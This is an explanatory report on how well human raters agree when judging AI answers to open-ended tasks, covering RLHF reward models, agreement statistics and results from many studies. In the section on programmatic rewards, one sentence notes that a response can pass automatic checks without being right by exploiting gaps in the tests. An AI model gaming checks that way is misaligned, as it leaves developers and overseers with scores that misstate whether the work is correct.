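# Human feedback on open-ended tasks: how far raters agree, and what that means for AI training and oversight

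## How human feedback is used and how agreement is measured

In AI training, human feedback means people's judgments of a model's answers, which developers use to change or test the model. Researchers call these people annotators, labelers or raters, and they may be crowdworkers, experts or ordinary users. Developers rely on raters most for tasks where nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good, and on those tasks two raters may well prefer different answers. How much they appear to disagree depends on the task and on the statistic researchers use to measure it.

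### From a choice to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. It starts with a language model that already follows instructions. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many of these judgments, called preference comparisons, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The raters' choices affect this last step only through the reward model's scores.

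The link between choices and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

P(A beats B) = logistic(rA − rB) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a two-point lead 88% and a three-point lead 95%. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

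Developers fit the reward model by making the raters' choices as probable as possible under it, which in practice means minimising −log(logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected)), averaged over all comparisons. Suppose the model puts A two points ahead of B. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.13 and little changes. If the rater chose B, the loss is 2.13 and training pulls the scores together. When raters split 71 to 29 over the same pair, the opposing adjustments balance at a gap of about 0.9 points. Disagreement therefore enters the reward model as a small gap between scores. The formula produces the same small gap whether everyone found the responses nearly equal or people held firm and opposite views.

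Converting a rater's opinion into a number loses information. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no tie, but training usually keeps only which response the rater preferred. Lambert points out that the preferred response may itself be wrong, only less so than the other. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book, he also lists what the single score combines, including honesty, tone, length and taste, as well as the effects of the rater's culture and the interface.

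Developers accept this because judging an answer is much easier than writing one. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written themselves. RLHF depends on this difference, so it becomes less reliable as answers get harder to judge.

### When a program supplies the reward

On a verifiable task, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to find the sum of the primes below 20, and a program extracts the final number from the response, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the code and tests whether the tenth number is 55. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds proof checkers such as Lean, database lookups and games with a winner. These checks involve no raters, so rater disagreement doesn't arise, but a response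 can still pass without being right, for example by exploiting a gap in the tests.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested whether training on tasks with checkable answers also makes models better at other tasks, by separately varying the training prompts and the source of the reward. Gains in mathematics and code hardly depended on either. Gains on open-ended tasks needed a reward model and grew as the training prompts became more open-ended, while gains from training with a verifier levelled off whatever the prompts were. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and LLM judges (language models that stand in for raters) scored the results, so part of the gain may come from the reward model favouring the same answers as the judges. Still, for now, open-ended tasks seem to need human judgment or a model that imitates it.

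### What "open-ended" bundles together

An open-ended task has no single checkable answer, and several different responses to it may be good. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes success on such tasks as ambiguous and multidimensional, with many valid outputs that may each satisfy only part of the request. Length and difficult subject matter often come along as well. These properties can occur separately, as a rough sorting of some common tasks makes plain:

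| Task | Checkable? | Many good answers? | Long? | Several criteria? | Beyond most raters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the primes below 20 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Function for Fibonacci numbers | yes | yes | no | few | often |
| Machine-checked proof of a hard theorem | yes | yes | yes | few | yes |
| Short poem about a goldfish | no | yes | no | some | no |
| Explanation of opportunity cost | partly | yes | no | yes | sometimes |
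| Research report | partly | yes | yes | yes | often |

Whether a task has many good answers is separate from whether those answers can be checked. There are many correct ways to write the Fibonacci function, and the same few tests can check all of them. A forecast has only one right answer, but nobody can check it until the outcome is known.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, warn that long or complex tasks add errors from fatigue, and they advise breaking the work into small chunks. When there are several criteria, two raters can agree on each one and still disagree overall. Both may find one explanation of opportunity cost clearer and the other more complete, but choose differently because one rater cares more about clarity. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, notes that experts on legal text apply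 specialised concepts consistently where other people may misread them. Experts can still disagree, though, as specialists in medical imaging do.

Raters also disagree because their tastes and beliefs differ. Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a scale from counting the words in a document, through describing an ambiguous image, to identifying sexist language. Disagreement about a word count is an error to correct, but disagreement about sexist language partly reflects who the raters are, so discarding it loses information. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) likewise treats high agreement as a goal for objective tasks but not for subjective ones. A low agreement figure for research reports could therefore come from tired raters, differences in taste, lack of knowledge or different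 weightings of the same criteria, and the figure alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

### Counting agreement

Raw agreement is how often two raters give the same judgment. If they compare 100 pairs of responses and pick the same winner 71 times, their raw agreement is 71%. But two raters who chose by coin toss would match about 50 times, so much of that agreement could be due to chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

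kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and a negative value is worse than chance. The chance term comes from how often each rater uses each label. In a preference comparison with the responses in random order, raters should pick the first and the second about equally often. Chance agreement is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and for a raw agreement of a the formula shrinks to

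kappa = (a − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2a − 1

Raw agreement of 71% therefore gives a kappa of 0.42, and 94% gives 0.88. Raters would get 0.42 if they always agreed on 42% of the pairs and tossed coins on the other 58%, matching on half of those by chance. By a common convention, 0.42 counts as "moderate" and 0.88 as "almost perfect", though James cautions that these thresholds are not universally accepted.

The shortcut holds only for two equally common choices. If raters can also choose a tie, and all three options are equally common, chance agreement drops from one half to one third, and the same 71% agreement gives a kappa of 0.57. Raw agreement rates from studies with and without ties are therefore not directly comparable.

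Kappa also misleads when one label dominates. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether AI assistants set aside a user's remembered preference when they should. Two raters checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly constructed. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so raw agreement was 99.5%, but kappa was 0. When one rater accepts everything and the other accepts 99.5% of pairs, they will agree on 99.5% of pairs regardless of which ones the second rater rejects. Chance agreement therefore equals observed agreement, which makes kappa 0.

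The same two raters judged whether each of 400 requests was natural and answerable. One accepted 397 and the other 394, and they rejected none of the same requests. Raw agreement was 97.75%, but kappa was −0.010. They also judged whether the preference applied in each situation. Those answers divided about evenly, and raw agreement of 99.25% gave a kappa of 0.985. Hardly any requests were bad, so the near-zero kappa on the first question reflects not carelessness but a lack of evidence that the raters would recognise the same bad requests.

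Raw agreement can also be high because one label is much more common than the others. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) examined ratings of the reasons forecasters gave for their predictions. When the ratings were reduced to high or low, pairs of raters agreed 68.6% of the time on average, close to the 71% above, but the average kappa was only 0.12. With the same raw agreement, kappa would have been 0.37 if high and low ratings had been equally common.

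Some researchers prefer Bennett's S, which assumes that every label is equally likely, regardless of how often each one occurs. With two labels, S always equals 2a − 1, so it would be 0.99 for the 200 pairs in *PairPref*. That value reflects how often the raters matched, but it is a poor guide to whether they could spot a faulty pair. Whichever coefficient a study reports, it is better to include the label counts too.

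Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of raters, including cases where some raters skipped some items:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Researchers using Krippendorff's alpha choose how to measure disagreement, so on a five-point scale they can count 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. With two raters, two labels and no missing ratings, alpha is very close to kappa and has the same weakness, so it is also 0 for the 200 pairs. Braylan and colleagues found that on complex tasks, such as translating text or drawing boxes on images, the acceptable level of alpha varies a good deal with the task and the chosen measure of disagreement. An alpha of 0.6 may therefore indicate acceptable agreement in one study but not in another.

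For numerical scores the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the things rated. In its simplest form,

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance among ratings of the same item)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has several versions, which can give different values for the same data. If one rater scores everything a point lower than another, the offset doesn't affect a version that measures consistency, but it lowers one that measures absolute agreement. The ICC also depends on how much the rated items vary in quality. The same raters, working just as carefully, will get a lower ICC on twenty competent essays than on twenty that range from dreadful to superb. This matters when comparing strong AI models, whose responses may all be fairly good.

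### Averaging over raters

Reliability means how consistently other raters, or the same rater later, would reproduce a judgment. A single judgment can be unreliable while the average of many is very stable. If R1 is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

Rk = k × R1 / (1 + (k − 1) × R1)

| One rater | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
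|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

In a typical case, *PainterBench* (2026) estimated the reliability of a single creativity rating at 0.39, using 11,075 drawings with a median of eight ratings each. The Spearman–Brown formula raises this to 0.84 for eight ratings. The same formula can be rearranged to find how many raters a study needs. A target reliability of 0.75 requires 3 × (1 − R1) / R1 raters, rounded up, where R1 is the reliability of one rating. For these drawings, that is five raters. Higher targets require many more raters. For the ratings of meaning in *SCRIBE* (2026), a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item without context and 25 to 29 with it.

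Panel size can also distort comparisons between groups. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reanalysed ratings of text summaries by panels of three experts and five crowdworkers. On relevance, the crowdworkers' average had a reliability of 0.82 and the experts' had 0.71, but most of that gap came from the two extra raters. The reliability of a single rater was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.48 for crowdworkers and 0.45 for experts. On consistency with the source text, it was 0.90 for experts and 0.50 for crowdworkers. A panel's reliability also limits how strongly any other rating can correlate with the panel's average. The maximum correlation is the square root of the panel's reliability, so even a perfect LLM judge would correlate with the experts' average on relevance at only about 0.845.

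The formula assumes that each added rater is as reliable as the others and correlates with them to the same degree. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), which applies it to LLM judges from different companies, treats the assumption as approximate and the result as an upper bound. An average can be reliable even when the raters don't agree closely. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored 140 samples of second-language speech. Their average had a reliability of about 0.98, but the typical correlation between two raters was about 0.4. Developers who collect one judgment per preference comparison get the reliability of one rater.

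### Reliability and validity

A judgment is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and no agreement statistic can establish that. If every rater slightly favours longer answers, that shared preference raises both kappa and the ICC, and averaging more ratings does not remove it.

Kraus and Kroll recount how a team at UCLA tried to classify television programmes by how violent they were, and concentrated on getting raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted. Conversely, an even split over which of two goldfish poems is better may accurately measure divided taste, and instructions that forced the raters to agree would make the measurement worse.

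Most open-ended tasks have no verifiable answer against which researchers can check raters' judgments. Written forecasts are a partial exception, because the event eventually happens or doesn't. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* fit two regressions on the same features of forecasters' explanations, one predicting raters' scores and the other predicting the forecasts' accuracy. The features had different weights in the two regressions, so what raters rewarded in an explanation differed from what was associated with accuracy.

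## Agreement rates for factual, subjective and open-ended judgments

Raters agree on about 94% of preference comparisons when one response is better by an objective standard, but on barely more than half when they choose between two short stories by capable models. Published rates for ordinary chatbot answers mostly lie between 60% and 80%. Some of this variation may come from differences between the studies, which used different raters, rules about ties and ways of choosing the responses. Comparisons within one study are better evidence. Each has weaknesses, but most also show that agreement falls as judgments become more subjective.

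### Rates from different datasets

The early RLHF papers reported agreement as a check on their data. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, the contractors who supplied the training comparisons agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023), which introduced a low-cost system for simulating human feedback, compared individual raters with the majority of the others and found 66% agreement. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023),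 experts judging chatbots' answers to the MT-Bench questions agreed 81% of the time, excluding ties.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a test set for LLM judges. Each pair of responses has a right answer because one follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In many pairs, the failing response has a more engaging tone or neater format, so a rater who judges by style will choose wrongly. Experts still agreed on about 94% of a sample of pairs.

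Three newer studies cover tasks where nobody can look up the answer. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts compared long research reports. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), raters predicted which reply another person had preferred in an emotional conversation. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students chose between short stories.

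| Study | What raters compared | Whose agreement | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | responses that do or don't follow an instruction | experts | 94% | 0.88 |
| MT-Bench, ties left out | chatbot answers | experts | 81% | 0.62 |
| MT-Bench, ties counted | chatbot answers | experts | 63% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT | answers to users' prompts | training contractors | 73% | 0.45 |
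| InstructGPT | answers to users' prompts | separate contractors | 77% | 0.55 |
| Lv and colleagues | research reports | experts | 71% | 0.43 |
| AlpacaFarm | answers to instructions | one rater with the majority of the others | 66% | not comparable |
| Anthropic | open-ended conversations | researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 0.26 |
| Lubrano and colleagues | replies in emotional conversations | three raters | 58% | 0.14 |
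| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | short stories, overall preference | seven students | 52% | 0.04 |

The last three studies added to the table reported their own kappa or alpha. The other corrected values are rough conversions that treat every option as equally common.

### What makes the rates hard to compare

The two MT-Bench rows come from the same experts, who agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% when they were counted. Correcting for chance closes only part of this gap, because excluding ties removes the comparisons raters found closest. When a study forbids ties, raters who see no difference must still pick a side, and their picks are close to random. Lv and colleagues forbade ties anyway, because allowing them in the pilot had made borderline pairs the noisiest part of the data.

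The rates also measure agreement between different parties. Agreement with a majority, as in AlpacaFarm, tends to be higher than agreement with one other person, because a majority vote reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Anthropic's figure measures agreement between two groups with different training and different ideas of the task, while most of the others measure agreement between colleagues. Careful selection does not necessarily raise agreement. OpenAI screened the contractors who produced its training data but not the separate group, whose members agreed with each other more often.

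The choice of pairs probably matters most. Suppose all raters share one scale of quality and make occasional errors as the Bradley–Terry formula describes. If each of them picks the better response with probability p, two of them agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

When the better response leads by one point, p is 73% and two raters agree 61% of the time. With a two-point lead they agree 79% of the time, and with a three-point lead 91%. The same raters, working just as carefully, could therefore produce nearly every rate in the table if given harder or easier pairs. LLMBar looked for pairs with a definite winner. Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports and kept the two best for each question, because they thought easy pairs teach a model little. Those choices must explain part of the 23-point difference between the two studies, but the table doesn't show how much.

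### Research reports on different topics

Comparisons within one study keep the raters, the instructions and the treatment of ties the same. The largest one here is from Lv and colleagues' study of 5,651 pairs of reports on questions in Chinese and English. The study used 16 raters with at least a master's degree, and three of them independently judged each pair.

Raters saw the two reports side by side in random order, without the names of the systems that wrote them. They had to read both in full before comparing them, which was expected to take 10 to 15 minutes, and any comparison finished in under three minutes was sent back for checking. They considered whether each report answered the question and how useful, complete and coherent it was. The instructions set no fixed weights for these criteria but ranked them for cases where they conflicted, with answering the question first and coherence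 last.

Overall kappa was 0.428 (95% interval 0.412 to 0.444), and raw agreement was 71.4%. All three raters agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would have given. Raw agreement understates the disagreement, because any two raters differed about 29% of the time, but at least one of the three experts dissented on 42% of the pairs.

Agreement varied by topic:

| Topic | Kappa | Approximate raw agreement |
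|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

Lv and colleagues describe the top two topics as more verifiable and the bottom two as inherently subjective. The order fits that description, but the differences are modest. If experts split in the same proportion on every pair of reports within a topic, law's kappa of 0.503 would mean that about 85% of them favoured the same report, and the arts' kappa of 0.348 would mean that about 80% did.

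On law, as on every other topic, raters gave an overall preference between two long reports, and an earlier filter had already removed reports with obvious factual errors, so the law questions were not verifiable tasks either. Topics differed in how much checkable material the reports contained, and may also have differed in the quality gap between the paired reports. If two reports on a regulation tend to differ more in quality than two reports on a film, raters will agree more on law even if taste plays no part. Familiarity with the topic is another possible cause, because raters could decline a pair as outside their expertise, but the study didn't match them to subjects.

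Keeping only the best two reports should lower agreement, but several other steps should raise it. Raters had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs before starting. The researchers also used hidden test pairs to catch raters who drifted, and the lead rater reviewed any batch whose kappa fell below 0.4. The 0.428 figure is best read as the agreement of a trained, supervised panel on deliberately difficult pairs. Unsupervised raters might well agree less on the same reports, and the trained panel would probably agree more on a random selection.

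### Length

Research reports are long as well as open-ended, but there is little direct evidence that length adds to disagreement between raters, and one study found no link. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had three raters score 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). The raters' scores correlated at between 0.525 and 0.627. Longer texts tended to get higher scores, with correlations of about 0.3, but the correlation between length and disagreement was close to zero, whether length was measured in characters, words or sentences.

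This is evidence against a simple rule that longer texts divide raters more, but it is only weak evidence about research reports. The longest text had 6,000 characters, or around two pages. The researchers set that limit partly because someone reading a longer text might forget the beginning and score only the end, so they left out the lengths at which this problem seemed likely. The raters also judged how subjective each text was, not which of two texts was better. And the test may not have covered the whole collection, because a nearby result, a correlation of −0.09 between disagreement and the raters' confidence, has a p-value consistent with about 300 texts rather than 1,000.

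In the same data, agreement depended more on genre than on length. Raters agreed most on web journalism and instructions such as recipes, and least on social media posts.

### Asking the same raters several questions

Keeping the texts fixed and changing the question isolates the kind of judgment more cleanly. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did this with writing meant to imitate a particular author. Each rater saw a sample of the author's prose, a request, and two responses from the same model, only one of which was generated using examples of the author's style. Three raters answered three questions about each of 396 cases: which response better covered the requested content, which was closer to the author's style, and which they would use if they had to write the reply themselves.

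Jangra and colleagues found agreement of 0.779 on content, 0.641 on style and 0.400 on use, which they call copy-editing. When the same raters repeated 129 of the cases a month later, the figures were 0.736, 0.615 and 0.385, respectively. The researchers conclude that style is more subjective than content and that preferences about use are more personal still.

The content question had four possible answers and the other two had five, so the raw agreement figures need adjusting. Converting them to Bennett's S, which accounts for the number of options, gives about 0.71, 0.55 and 0.25 and leaves their ranking unchanged.

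A more serious problem is that the most common answer to all three questions was some version of "both". The first, second and third raters made a decisive choice in only 91, 35 and 43 of the 396 cases, respectively. High agreement on content may therefore mostly reflect a shared view that the two responses said the same thing, which is unsurprising when one model answered the same request twice. If raters chose "both" 85% of the time, for example, they would match on at least 72% of cases by chance, and an agreement of 0.779 would be much less impressive. Raters who see no difference between two responses do agree, but their judgments can't train a reward model to prefer one of them.

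Agreement on use is low because raters could say that they would combine the two responses or that they would be happy with either. Two people who think the responses are equally good can give different answers because they have different writing habits, and the statistic counts this as disagreement. The study's ordering is probably right, but "more subjective" covers several different things here.

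### Yes-or-no questions and preferences

Lubrano and colleagues come closer to comparing a narrow judgment with an overall one. Their benchmark contains 200 real conversations between people and chatbots on topics such as money, family and romance. After each conversation, the participant went back through it turn by turn, answering yes-or-no questions about what the chatbot had done and what they would have wanted. They then ranked three versions of the reply: the original, a second attempt by the chatbot after it had learned their preferences, and one the participant had written.

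In a pilot, three other people read seven of the conversations and tried to predict those answers. Pairs of raters agreed an average of 74.6% of the time on the yes-or-no questions about what the participant wanted, with kappa ranging from 0.38 to 0.51. They agreed 57.6% of the time on which of two replies the participant preferred, with kappa ranging from −0.02 to 0.23. Both tasks had two options, so the number of options doesn't explain the difference.

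Because the participants had recorded their own views, the pilot also shows how accurately the raters predicted them. The three raters predicted between 74% and 81% of the yes-or-no answers correctly, but between 50% and 72% of the preferences. One rater turned out to be the participant from one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, this person reproduced 80.5% of their own yes-or-no answers and 60% of their own preferences. This is only one person and one conversation, but it suggests that some of the disagreement about preferences doesn't come from differences between people.

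One possible explanation is that a yes-or-no question isolates a single property, such as whether the person wanted advice, while a preference requires the rater to weigh several. The pilot can't establish this because it covered only seven conversations and its raters were guessing at somebody else's wishes, whereas ordinary preference raters give their own. Two of the three replies were also written to satisfy the same stated wishes, so some of the pairs were probably close. Narrow questions don't guarantee agreement either. On two four-option questions about the whole conversation, one of which asked how clearly the participant's emotions came through, raters matched only 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

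### Stories

Agreement is lowest in creative writing. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, seven undergraduates in English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, a model trained to reason at length (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) wrote one story, and a related model without that training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3) wrote the other from the same premise. The readers chose the stronger story in each pair on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional force and narrative complexity, and then the one they preferred overall.

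Raw agreement averaged 53.9% across the six questions, and Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.070. Alpha was highest for empathy (0.186) and lowest for narrative complexity (0.018), and it was 0.038 for overall preference. A single reader's choice on one of the five criteria had a reliability of about 0.08, so a panel would need around 35 readers for its average to reach a reliability of 0.75.

The researchers argue that this comes from real differences between readers rather than carelessness. The readers kept a steady pace, although the fastest took a median of under two minutes to read two stories and answer six questions. They also had consistent leanings, with one choosing the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in only 36.7%. For six of the seven, overall preference matched the closest criterion with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83, which random clicking wouldn't produce.

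To find out what each reader cared about, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each one, predicting the overall preference from the five specific choices. Two readers relied mainly on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave substantial weight to most of the criteria. The written comments also showed different priorities. On one pair that split the readers four to three, one reader praised a story for being straightforward about the stages of life, and another chose the other story for going deeper into the main character.

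This is decent evidence that the readers had different priorities, but that can't be the whole explanation. They also disagreed about what was in the stories, since they hardly agreed on authenticity (0.037) or engagement (0.061). If they had seen the same qualities and only weighed them differently, they would have agreed on each criterion and differed only in their overall preference. Some readers may also have picked a favourite first and then made their specific choices to fit, which would also explain why those choices matched their overall preference.

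The researchers also cite three pairs on which all seven readers had the same overall preference, as a sign that readers converge when one story is clearly better. If every reader had chosen at random, each pair would have had a 1 in 64 chance of a unanimous result, so about one would be expected among the 60 pairs. Three is more than that, but the difference is small enough that it is only weak evidence of convergence.

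The stories were also close in quality, which may matter most. An earlier study used the same five criteria on 97 stories, some by people posting on Reddit and some by language models from 2023, including weak ones. The average of five readers' scores had a reliability of 0.60, while the corresponding figure for the newer pairs is about 0.27. The earlier readers were different people and scored each story from one to five instead of choosing between two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the quality gap. But it does show that people can agree fairly well on which stories are good when some of them are bad.

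### Twenty-five ratings for each answer

Three or seven raters can show that opinion is divided, but they give only a rough idea of how. Preference datasets such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have only a handful of judgments per item. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 per item for *Artificial Hivemind*. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, such as a request for a metaphor about time. For 50 of these, they gathered 15 responses each and had 25 people score every response from one to five. They also formed ten pairs of responses per request and had 25 people judge whether they had a strong preference, a weak one or none. The two tasks produced 31,250 judgments.

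Raters usually disagreed. Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when answers are spread evenly over all the options. Most pairs were towards the high end, and for some, about the same number of people chose each option. Two responses could also have similar average scores even though different people liked them.

The researchers then compared the average human scores with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four LLM judges. The correlations fell when they looked only at responses of similar quality, and again when they looked only at responses that divided raters. They conclude that current models are poorly calibrated for such cases. A reward model may give two equally popular answers very different scores, and training will then push the language model towards the higher-scoring one.

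The concern is reasonable, but falling correlations are weak evidence for it. Like the ICC, a correlation shrinks when the things compared become more alike. For example, if a reward model's scores correlate with human averages at 0.7 across all responses, the correlation drops to about 0.44 among responses whose human averages are half as spread out, even if the model's errors stay the same size. Responses that divide raters usually have middling averages, so the correlation falls among them for the same reason. The results show that reward models are less informative on close and contested answers, but not that they make larger errors there.

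The story study contains a more direct example of a model missing human disagreement. Its LLM judge, which combined several models, had done fairly well on the older stories, where its scores correlated with human averages at 0.644. On the new pairs, it favoured the reasoning model 98.3% of the time, compared with 55.2% of human votes. It also erred when readers were unanimous. In one pair, all seven preferred the DeepSeek-V3 story, but the judge scored the other story higher. Stories with shorter sentences tended to get higher scores from the judge, which may explain part of its preference for GPT-5. But the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of similar length, and the judge still favoured R1 in 19 of 20 pairs.

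LLM judges also did poorly in two other tests. GPT-5 picked the experts' majority choice on the report pairs 59.9% of the time. When Jangra and colleagues kept only the cases where a rater had made a definite choice, GPT-4.1's agreement with the raters had an alpha of about 0.08. Both tests used close pairs, and the second included few cases.

### Small differences or different tastes

None of these studies can fully separate small gaps in quality from differences in taste. Nearly equal responses and firm, opposite views can produce the same agreement rate and the same small gap in a reward model's scores. For example, if 73% of people firmly prefer one response and 27% firmly prefer the other, two raters agree 61% of the time. They agree at the same rate when everyone shares the same taste but the better response scores only one point higher.

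If raters disagree because the responses are nearly equal in quality, choosing the worse one does little harm, and adding raters will eventually show which is better. If they disagree because their tastes differ, adding raters will only measure the split more precisely, and any single choice will leave a sizeable group with a response they dislike.

The way studies usually select material makes the problem worse. Studies of strong models tend to compare good responses with other good responses, so the tasks with the most room for taste are often also the ones where the responses differ least in quality. This applies to the reports, the imitations and the stories.

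Even a measure designed for disagreement can run the two together. For pairs, Jiang and colleagues scored disagreement as

1 − (votes for the more popular response + half the ties) / all votes

If 13 of 25 people prefer one response and 12 prefer the other, the score is 0.48. If all 25 say the responses are equally good, the score is 0.50. This measure therefore ranks unanimous agreement on a tie as slightly more contested than an almost even split. The individual votes would separate the two cases, because they show whether raters had strong opposing preferences or all called a tie.

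## Experts judging research reports and professional work

Subject experts catch errors in long or technical answers that other raters miss, but they still often disagree with each other about which piece of work is better. Published rates of agreement between experts on research reports range from 55% to 84%, and the variation seems to depend partly on how far apart the reports were in quality.

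### From volunteers to hired experts

In 2021 the only large public dataset of long answers came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, asked volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, to compare paragraph-length answers to questions from the forum, then interviewed them. The volunteers often couldn't tell whether an answer about history or biology was right, even though they could use Wikipedia. They spent about two minutes on each pair and struggled most with answers that were partly correct but repeated or contradicted themselves. They said experts would be better judges of accuracy, though this evidence comes from interviews rather than agreement rates.

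Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, followed that advice and hired 13 experts in seven fields, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject. Each expert compared 20 pairs of answers, spent 15 to 30 minutes on each pair, and wrote a paragraph justifying the choice. Some pairs had one answer from GPT-3 and one from a Reddit user. The others had two answers from Reddit users, one with more upvotes.

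| Field | Experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 0.65 |
| Biology | 3 | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 0.50 |
| Economics | 2 | 0.40 |

Chemistry, law and technology had one expert each, so agreement could not be measured. The ranking of the other four fields by agreement means little, because with 20 pairs and two raters, a kappa of 0.50 has a margin of error of nearly 0.4. Still, the history experts, who had the longest human answers to read (356 words on average), agreed the most.

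The experts seemed to look for different things than crowdworkers. Xu and colleagues compared 50 written justifications by experts with 50 by crowdworkers from an earlier OpenAI project. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and six times for crowdworkers. One expert preferred an explanation of baldness that covered two causes to one that covered a single theory, and added that both had left out genetics. The counts are only a rough comparison because the two groups judged different questions.

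Experts still disagreed about which answer was better overall, despite their greater knowledge. Xu and colleagues attributed the remaining disagreement to experts giving different weight to the same properties. They also found that experts agreed more when comparing a popular human answer with a less popular one than when comparing a human answer with GPT-3's.

### Five experts, three reports at a time

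AI systems now write research reports that take far longer to judge than a Reddit answer. The closest study of how experts judge them is *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI. The team was checking ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores reports on computer science questions for coverage, relevance and two aspects of their citations. To test whether the judge agreed with experts, they also had to measure how far the experts agreed with each other.

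The researchers hired five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree. Four worked in computer science and one in mathematics. For each of 200 questions, an expert read three reports drawn from six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Reading and ranking each set took 45 to 50 minutes. The researchers told the experts to follow their own preferences. Two experts ranked each set, and the researchers split each ranking into three pairwise comparisons, giving 600 pairs across the 200 questions.

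The experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the report pairs. They could choose one report, the other, or a tie, so chance agreement could have been as low as a third, which would make kappa about 0.33. If the experts rarely declared ties, chance agreement was closer to a half and kappa closer to 0.10.

Hwang and colleagues scored agreement strictly, counting a full disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. They say that giving half credit in these cases would raise agreement to 82.9%, but that can't be right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%. The 82.9% figure would make sense if they had given full credit. In that case, the experts picked opposite winners on only about 17% of pairs, and most of their disagreements were over whether to call a tie.

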